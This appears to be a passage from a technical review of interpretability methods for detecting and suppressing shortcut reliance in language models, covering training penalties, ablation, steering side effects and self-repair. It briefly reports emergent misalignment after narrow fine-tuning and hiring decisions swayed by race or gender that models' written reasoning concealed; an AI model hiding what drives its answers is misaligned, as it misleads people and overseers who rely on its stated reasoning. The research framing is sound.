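Removing the shared features lowered the probability far more than removing the same number of other active features at random. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of the drop poorly. When the overlap was above its median, the drop was also above its median only about 54% of the time. In a case study, some shared features mattered to the answer but did not appear in the written reasoning.

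Their method is ambiguous because features at the answer position may only represent the answer the model is about to give. Removing them would then lower that answer's probability however the model had reached it. Removing the same number of the most active features had only a slightly larger effect, which is consistent with this concern. To apply the idea to steering, researchers could identify features that represent the professor's suggestion, remove them from steered replies, and check whether the answer changes more often when the model credits the professor in its reasoning than when it writes that it ignored the suggestion.

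## Suppressing shortcuts during training

Steering vectors and head ablations have to be applied every time the model runs. If researchers can locate a shortcut during training, they can try to stop the model from learning to rely on it, and if they succeed, the finished model needs no edit.

### Probe entanglement

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, two models with about a billion parameters, on data with one of three shortcuts:

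- *Capitalisation*: negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- *Speaker prefix*: positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- *Word overlap*: when one sentence followed from another, the two usually shared many words. This is much like the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied.

Singh varied the share of training examples that fitted the shortcut, then measured accuracy on tests where the shortcut always worked and on tests where it didn't help. Accuracy on the second kind of test is *clean accuracy*, and the difference between the two accuracies is the *robustness gap*. Llama's clean accuracy was 93.2% when none of the training reviews had the capitalisation shortcut, but 49.0%, no better than guessing, when 99% of them did.

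To see how the shortcut relates to the task inside the model, Singh trained two linear probes at each layer, one for the right label and one for the shortcut. With w_c and w_s for their weights, *entanglement* is the absolute cosine of the angle between them:

CDRE = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

CDRE stands for Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement. Entanglement is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for directions along the same line. In the earlier two-dimensional example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) have an entanglement of 0.6, so every intervention on v also changed the reading along u. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when its direction lines up with the task direction. A shortcut at right angles to the task could be easy to read from the activations without affecting the answer much.

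### A penalty on entanglement

If the hypothesis is right, pushing the two directions apart during training should help. Singh added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_task + 0.1 × L_CDRE

The penalty grows with the correlation between the model's last-layer activations along the two probe directions. These directions change as the model learns, so Singh updated them every 10 steps after step 50.

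For comparison, Singh also tested *Just Train Twice*, which trains a model, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and gives them five times the weight in a second round of training. The results below are for training sets in which 99% of examples fit the shortcut.

| Shortcut | Model | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | With the penalty | Just Train Twice | Gap, ordinary training | Gap with the penalty |
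|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% | 30.2 | 20.3 |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% | 37.4 | 27.3 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 11.5 | 11.6 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% | 15.0 | 4.8 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 13.0 | 2.6 |

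Clean accuracy rises by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where the penalty helped and falls by exactly 0.2 points in both cases where it did not. This is strange because, with 2,000 test examples, sampling noise alone would typically shift a gain of this size by at least 0.7 points, even if the penalty worked equally well every time. Singh tested the penalty with only one random seed. An appendix includes results for other seeds, but only for the effect of varying the shortcut's share and for the entanglement curves.

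The word-overlap gains are also surprising because Singh found that clean accuracy on this task dropped only modestly as the bias increased. A gain of 10 points may therefore be more than the accuracy lost to the shortcut. The size of the gains is doubtful until someone repeats the experiment.

Even if the reported results are right, the penalty did not stop the models from using capitalisation. After the penalty, Llama still did 20 points worse without the capitals, although its entanglement had fallen from 0.28 to 0.07. Its accuracy on reviews that fit the shortcut, calculated by adding the gap to the clean accuracy, was 99.8% before the penalty and 99.9% after it.

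#### The speaker prefix

Probes could decode the speaker prefix from the activations perfectly or almost perfectly. But after ordinary training, the prefix's entanglement with the task was 0.007 for Llama and 0.009 for Gemma, less than is typical of two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space. The penalty therefore had very little entanglement to reduce, and it did not help. Singh concludes that entanglement can indicate when a shortcut is harmful and when suppressing it is worthwhile.

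The first half of this conclusion is doubtful. The speaker prefix lowered the models' scores by 14.0 and 11.5 points, nearly as much as word overlap did (15.0 and 13.0), so a shortcut can do considerable damage with almost no entanglement. One possible reason is that a probe's direction may differ from the features that drive the output, as Tiwari and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Singh's plots of entanglement during training, which come from runs with different amounts of training data, also make the contrast less clear. In these plots, the speaker prefix and word overlap have similar entanglement, roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for Llama. If the two shortcuts are about equally entangled, entanglement can't explain why the penalty helped with only one of them.

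### Reweighting examples and projecting gradients

Singh's penalty requires someone to identify the shortcut and label examples of it. In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead look for training examples that seem to teach a shortcut, whatever it is. They call their method *shortcut-aware reasoning training*.

It uses a small validation set in which only the true rule gives the right answer. Let g_s be the gradient of the loss on training example s, and g_V the average gradient on the validation set. The method measures two things:

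A = cos(g_s, g_V)

R = the answer tokens' share of the total gradient size

If A is low, learning from the example does little to improve the model on the validation set. If R is high, the example mostly teaches the model what to answer rather than how to reason. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the *ShortcutScore* S and the example's weight in training are:

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

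weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and a weight of about 0.17, so it has about a sixth of its usual influence.

The second part of the method changes the direction of the gradients. When A is below 0.3, it subtracts the projection of g_s on g_V:

g_s′ = g_s − (g_s · g_V / ‖g_V‖²) g_V

Suppose g_V = (1, 0). A gradient of (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3), which removes the part that works against the validation set. A gradient of (1, 4) has an A of about 0.24, which is also below 0.3, so it becomes (0, 4) and loses a part that would have helped. Cao and colleagues describe the removed part as non-transferable, which is true only when A is negative. They also halve the gradient from the answer tokens when R is above 0.5.

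#### Results on synthetic tasks

They tested the method on a transformer with 3.2 million parameters, several hundred times smaller than Singh's models. One of the three synthetic tasks was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. The shortcut was to check whether the first number was at least 5. The training data followed the shortcut in 70% of examples and the true rule in the rest.

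The full comparison has eleven baselines. The table shows results averaged over the three tasks for ordinary training, three of the stronger baselines, and each of the method's two parts on its own.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Training for the worst-performing group, with the shortcut labelled | 73.5% | 36.0% |
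| Removing examples estimated to be harmful | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Removing examples the model is very confident about | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Gradient projection only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Both | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The combined method performs far better than the baselines, but its validation set provides 500 examples of the true rule. The eleven baselines don't include the obvious one of adding those examples to the training data, and they may not have had access to the examples. If the shortcut determined the labels in 70% of the training data, a sum such as 6 + 1 would usually have had the wrong label, and a method couldn't have told from the training data alone which rule was right.

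The reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the analysis of different settings, the chosen settings score 87.6% and 74.2% rather than 92.5% and 87.9%, and Cao and colleagues do not explain the difference. ShortcutScore also detected shortcuts less well than simply flagging examples on which the model was very confident. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts flagged, was 0.64, compared with 0.69 for the simpler method.

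The experiment provides little evidence about written explanations. It scores reasoning quality, but on the arithmetic task this score equals accuracy for every method with published results.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning* in 2025. A researcher chooses directions that represent an unwanted concept and removes them from the model's activations during fine-tuning. After training, the model can run without the ablation.

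The two-dimensional example shows why this might work. Suppose a later part of the model computes a score q·h, and a training step adds a small multiple of h to q. If h = (4, 2), the step makes the score more sensitive to the shortcut direction v = (0.6, 0.8), because h has a reading of 4 along v. If the researcher has projected out v, the step instead adds a multiple of (1.6, −1.2), which has a reading of zero along v. When the researcher restores v after training, the score is no more sensitive to v than it was before training, but any reliance on v that the model already had also returns.

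SHIFT followed by retraining works similarly for a small classifier, except that the unwanted features stay off.

Ablating features during training may suppress a behaviour that persists when they are ablated only at run time. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that setting four SAE features to zero while a model generated text left an unwanted behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced the behaviour to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The paper's explanation is that other features compensate at run time. The extra training might also have contributed, and repeating the fine-tuning without holding the features at zero would test this.

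#### Blocking new reliance on a direction

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to concept ablation: someone must know which concept to remove, and ablation removes the concept even where the model needs it for the task.

Their alternative, GRASP, starts by fine-tuning the model normally. It then takes the change in each weight matrix and finds the largest component of that change, a pattern abᵀ made from two unit vectors a and b. Finally, it fine-tunes the original model again, subtracting this pattern from every gradient G:

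G′ = G − (aᵀGb) abᵀ

If the pattern is just the top right entry of a 2 × 2 matrix, training can change the other three entries but not that one. The model therefore keeps what it had already learned along the pattern but can't easily add to it.

GRASP assumes that the unwanted concept changes the weights more strongly and more uniformly than the task does. If the task caused the largest change, GRASP would interfere with learning it, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before removing it.

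GRASP was tested on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code, GRASP eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the task performance gain from ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. These experiments concern what else a model learns while learning a task, so they don't test whether GRASP can stop a model from copying a professor's suggestion.

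#### Artefacts in hospital notes

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) combined SAEs with ablation during fine-tuning. Their models read discharge notes from intensive care patients and predict who will die within 30 days. Such models may rely on templates, separators and other artefacts instead of the patient's condition.

Mu and Chen had a language model label each SAE feature three times. They removed a feature only if all three labels described it as unrelated to mortality and as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' identities. They then trained the later layers on the edited activations. In this version, the trained model still needs the edit when it runs.

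In one of the better results, AUROC rose from 0.832 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.858. The rise in AUROC was statistically significant in four of the eight main comparisons. The area under the precision-recall curve did not improve significantly in any of the eight. This measure is often more informative for rare outcomes, and fewer than 4% of these patients died. All runs used one random seed.

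A control experiment removed the same number of features that the labels did connect with mortality. This made predictions worse, while removing the artefact features made them better, so the benefit depends on which features are removed.

It is less clear that the artefacts were shortcuts. SHIFT lost some accuracy where the shortcut worked, whereas this method often improved predictions on notes from the same hospital as the training data, so the artefacts may have acted more like noise. Notes from another hospital would be a better test.

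### Shortcut-free training data

If researchers know what the shortcut is, they can also remove it from the training data. When Mu and Chen deleted the artefacts from the notes before fine-tuning, AUROC in the same setting reached 0.855, almost as high as with their SAE method. Neither method helped consistently in other settings.

Singh's experiments suggest that even a few examples without the shortcut can help a lot. When the share of training reviews with the capitalisation shortcut was lowered from 99% to 95%, the robustness gap fell from about 51 points to 17.8 for Llama and from about 39 to 19.0 for Gemma. The penalty reduced the gap by only about 10 points, although it was tested in separate runs with more data. Adding more examples that all fit the shortcut would probably not have the same effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a theoretical argument for this in *The Paradox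 of Outcome Optimization*, assuming that the shortcut predicts the reward and is easier to learn than the reasoning.

#### Auditing theory-of-mind datasets

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might solve a dataset, then tested each rule on unseen examples. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features such as the length of an option predicted the right answer.

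Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts. Hi-ToM has questions such as where one character thinks another believes an object is. A rule based on the object's location when a particular character leaves was right 95% of the time.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, another dataset with shortcuts, to see what a model learns from such data. Accuracy on ExploreToM rose from 62.0% to between 94.3% and 96.1%, depending on the training method, but accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to between 34.0% and 35.3%.

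They also trained the model on OpenToM, which passed the audit, and tested it on two other datasets.

| Training on OpenToM | Accuracy on ToMATO | Accuracy on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ToMATO by more than 10 points, so choosing data without known shortcuts was not enough by itself. When the researchers changed details in OpenToM stories to alter the right answer, the supervised model's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0%, and the reinforcement-learning model's from 89.1% to 81.2%. The supervised model may have been using cues that the audit missed.

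This is weaker evidence than cleaning a single dataset would provide. ExploreToM and OpenToM differ in more than their shortcuts, and the researchers used different tests after training on each. Hi-ToM also has its own shortcut, so it is not an ideal test of reasoning. A more direct experiment would be to remove the shortcut from ExploreToM, keep everything else as similar as possible, and train the model again.

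In the study, a language-model judge gave lower scores to written reasoning from models trained on ExploreToM than to reasoning from the untrained model. In one example, a model trained on shortcut data starts to break the problem down step by step and tracks some beans from place to place. It then gives what Jack saw as its answer to the question of what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks, without working through the beliefs in between.

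This could be an explanatory shortcut, though the text alone doesn't show how the model got its answer. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the right answer and format, so a model could earn full reward with steps that did not support its answer. But rewarding the steps as well can make the written reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer.

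## Measuring the side effects of suppression

Suppose removing a direction from a model's activations makes it follow the professor's suggestion in 10% of replies instead of 40%. The model may have stopped relying on the professor, or it may now make less use of everything in the prompt. Either could explain the drop, so a researcher also has to check whether the model still uses other information in the prompt as much as before.

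### What a test should include

In this example, the researcher should also:

- remove random directions of equal size, to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect
- make the same intervention at other layers, heads or token positions
- test the model on unrelated tasks
- check that its text is still fluent
- measure how far the probabilities of its outputs shift, including when its answers stay the same
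- test cases where the suppressed information is legitimately useful, such as a request to summarise the professor's opinion.

Random directions are an imperfect control. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) points out that disturbing some directions in activation space does more damage than disturbing others. A random direction may do little damage just because the model makes little use of it. A stricter control is a vector built in the same way as the real one, but after shuffling the examples between the two groups. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a control of this kind in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* The shuffled vector tends to lie along directions in which the activations vary, and the researcher can rescale it to the same length as the real one.

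Unrelated tasks are also an imperfect check, because nobody can test them all. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that a steering strength can satisfy every benchmark the researchers chose to protect and still degrade abilities those benchmarks don't cover. It helps to set some tasks aside and test them only after choosing the strength.

Shifts in probability can reveal a change that accuracy misses. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 before an intervention and 0.7 after it, the answer is still "yes". The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the original probabilities p with the new ones q:

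Σ p log(p/q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.12

The divergence would be zero if suppression had changed nothing. Its value is hard to interpret alone, but a researcher can compare it with the divergence that the random control produces.

### How small a loss a test can detect

Suppose a model gets 70% of 40 independent questions right. The standard error is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) ≈ 0.072

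That is about 7 percentage points, so an accuracy of 65% on another 40 questions would be unremarkable.

Using the same questions before and after the intervention makes side effects easier to detect, because only the answers that change matter. But with 40 questions, few answers change. If four right answers become wrong and no wrong answers become right, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, yet the probability that four changes would all go the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Meeting the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least six changes, all in the same direction, which is a loss of 15 points.

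A researcher would need about 310 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss if the same questions are used before and after suppression and 10% of the answers change. If the questions are different, the researcher would need about 1,370 per condition. The damage check for DECOY's head knockout used 40 families of closely related questions, so it could easily have missed a loss of this size. Even if the researcher sets a tolerance of 5 points in advance, a model with a true loss of 5 points will pass about half the time.

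In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They steered three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards one behaviour at a time, such as conciseness or showing initiative. Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. They tested each steering direction with up to 96 prompts and 20 replies per prompt.

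Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the smallest detectable effect was 0.10 to 0.12. With 24 prompts instead of 96, the smallest detectable effect would roughly double, so the test would miss about half of the side effects found with 96. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so most of the side effects came from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

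### Features with several functions

Suppressing a feature can cause side effects when the feature has more than one function. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) gives an example from a toy model that has to represent 32 artificial properties in 8 dimensions. The model represented two of these properties on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. An SAE trained on the model learned a single feature for the whole line, and this feature was the closest match for both properties.

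The feature was always active when the first property was present and never when only the second was. A researcher who thought it represented the second property and set it to zero would remove the first property and leave the second unchanged. Steering along the feature's direction could affect both, since pushing towards one pushes away from the other.

To measure such damage, Bal uses *ablation specificity*:

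change in the targeted property / average change in the others

For the better of two SAEs, the median ratio was about 134. With 31 other properties, this means that together they changed about 23% as much as the target. In an SAE with 65,000 features, the same ratio would mean that the other features together changed nearly 500 times as much as the target. The average can also hide one large change among many small ones, so researchers should report the total and the largest change too.

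The toy model was built to make these problems easy to study. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small and found that a few features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. This suggests a similar problem in a real model, but only 7 of the 83 concepts had a close match.

### Directions shared with the task

A shortcut can also share part of a direction with the task, as u and v do in the two-dimensional example. Singh's entanglement penalty is meant to reduce this overlap. But the angle between two directions predicts side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

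Side effects can differ depending on which of two behaviours the researcher steers. In Gemma-3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly for these pairs.

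Later layers transform what a researcher adds to a model's activations, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict the transformation. They used unsteered text to learn how activations at the steering layer relate to activations a few layers later, then used probes at the later layer to estimate the effect on each behaviour. For the side effects they flagged as large, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. These predictions can help researchers choose which side effects to test for, but researchers still need to run the tests.

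A single pattern, ranging from terse replies to replies with more explanation and initiative, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. This matters particularly for explanatory templates, because an intervention that seems to suppress a template may just make the model explain less. Checking reply length would not be enough to rule this out, since length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects.

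### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can partly restore what an intervention removes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person played. When the researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. When the researchers replaced middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

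Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing, called *self-repair*, when they replaced the output of individual heads in several families of models. They measure it as:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

DE is the head's direct effect, its own contribution to the logit of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

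The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without a head that had been helping. An average can therefore hide replies where suppression failed and others where it overshot.

Some of the compensation occurs without any component responding to the ablation. Before a transformer turns the residual stream into token scores, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. Suppose the vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first entry becomes 3/5 = 0.60. If ablating a head changes the vector to (3, 2), the length falls to about 3.6 and the first entry becomes 0.83. Token scores that depend on the first entry therefore change too, even though the ablation removed nothing from it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

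#### Compensation that was already there

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like compensation is a component doing what it always does. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the signal for the answer. The researchers varied this signal with a strength λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false statements, and −1 reverses it. They found that the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

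E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. Normally, the component contributes −2, which works against the model's answer. When the researcher removes the signal, it contributes 1, which supports the answer. An ordinary ablation shows only these two points, so the component seems to switch on in response to the damage. Testing intermediate strengths shows that it was already responding in proportion to the signal's strength.

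Of 81 later components, 68 depended reliably on the signal in this way, and 52 of those worked against it. These proportions may differ elsewhere, because the researchers selected components whose weights favoured words for true or false. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest, perhaps because the two studies measured different components in different ways.

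For shortcut suppression, this is a reason to try several strengths instead of only switching a component off, and to search for the shortcut again afterwards. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) did something similar in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model found them with an AUROC of only 0.603. Comparing each head's role before and after removing the main heads raised the AUROC to 0.941.

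#### Compensation for steering

Models may also counteract a direction that a researcher adds. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer counteracted it more strongly.

If steering adds 5 along some direction and the next layer cancels 80% of it, only 1 remains. A researcher might then steer more strongly, which also increases any disturbance that the next layer does not cancel. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation may explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, and they propose steering along directions that the next layer does not cancel. They haven't tested either idea.

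Compensation can even appear in the model's text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B away from its task. In 3.8% of cases, the model interrupted itself with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the task while the steering continued. A test that covers only the first few sentences of a reply would miss these corrections. The researchers warn that the same tendency could undo helpful steering.

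### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) measured some wider side effects of suppression in a realistic task. They asked models whether to interview job applicants, using pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names and pronouns.

With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate kept differences in interview rates between demographic groups small. When the researchers added details such as a company's description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' reasoning did not reveal this bias. In 63 cases where the demographic details changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, the model never mentioned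 race or gender in its reasoning.

The researchers then found directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples. Instead of removing each direction, they moved the reading along it to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

h′ = h − (v·h − b)v

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the midpoint is 3.7 and h = (4, 2) has a reading of 4. Setting the reading to the midpoint gives (3.82, 1.76), while removing the direction gave (1.6, −1.2). After either edit, the reading no longer depends on the group, but the midpoint edit lowers the useful reading along u only from 4 to 3.82, while removing the direction lowers it to 1.6. This may be why the midpoint edit worked better in practice. In preliminary tests, setting the readings to zero made Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

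The edit requires access to activations, so the researchers tested it on four open-weight models. It usually reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, although the directions came from examples without college affiliations. The side effects varied widely between models.

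| Model | MMLU score | Share of applicants accepted, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% → 79.82% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% → 75.19% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% → 76.18% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% → 69.48% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is about 0.4 points. On a test of that size, Gemma-3 12B's loss of 3.71 points would clearly be real, while Mistral's loss of 0.10 points could easily be noise.

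The acceptance rates are more worrying. With simple prompts, they changed by at most 1.8 points. They changed more with realistic prompts, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. But correcting bias can't explain all of the change in Gemma-3 12B. If race and gender each made a difference of 12 points, and the edit raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would rise by about 12 points, but it rose by 13.5. The model seems to have become more lenient towards all groups, which a measure of the difference between groups would not detect.

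Neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate tests cases where the suppressed information is useful. For example, an employer who also uses the edited model to write to applicants would want to know whether it still uses the right pronouns.

### Steering compared with prompting

A developer considering an intervention also needs to know whether a simpler method would work as well with fewer side effects. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive.

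*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later brought the performance of SAEs close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, by using supervision to select and label the features. The original result therefore seems to have depended partly on which features the researchers chose.

AxBench checks only whether replies stay fluent and relevant to the instruction. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness, and compared 23 methods on the same two models. The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. A separate language model scored each quality from 0 to 2. The other languages tested were Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

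| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

A-PSR trains a direction and varies how strongly it applies that direction from token to token. It expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but its English replies lost over four times as much relevance. Of these four methods, the difference of averages strengthened the concept least and lost the most fluency. Its side effects were about twice as large in the other languages as in English, so testing only in English would have understated them.

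Across a wider set of eleven measures, any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. The average weights every measure equally, so a developer who cares mostly about one of them might prefer a different method. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the improvement, so a higher score can also be a side effect.

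These comparisons test whether a method can add a concept to a reply, which a prompt can request directly, so they don't show that prompting is the best way to suppress a shortcut. In the hiring experiments, the models already had instructions not to discriminate, and the internal edit reduced the bias that remained. Every suppression study should include prompting as a baseline, but the best method may depend on the shortcut. The rankings also come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and may not hold for the strongest current ones.

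### Controls in the suppression studies

The table lists the main comparisons and checks for damage in experiments that tried to suppress a shortcut or a related behaviour. Only two rows include random interventions, and most checks use the same kind of task as the suppression.

| Study | Comparisons | Checks for damage |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks (hiring) | Instructions against bias; setting directions to zero | MMLU; acceptance rates |
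| Marks and colleagues (SHIFT) | Removing the same number of neurons | Accuracy where the shortcut works |
| Tiwari and colleagues (truth probe) | Random features; features aligned only with the probe | Accuracy; whether answers were still valid |
| Mishra and colleagues (DECOY) | Random perturbations; other layers and heads; activations from other questions | Accuracy on 40 other families of physics questions |
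| Nguyen and colleagues (cue steering) | Other ways of building the vector; vectors from other cues and datasets | Cue use; accuracy; degenerate text |
| Singh (entanglement penalty) | Just Train Twice | Accuracy with and without the shortcut |
| Cao and colleagues (shortcut-aware training) | Eleven other methods; each part of the method alone | Overall accuracy |
| Mu and Chen (hospital notes) | Removing the same number of relevant features; deleting artefacts from the text | Accuracy of mortality predictions |
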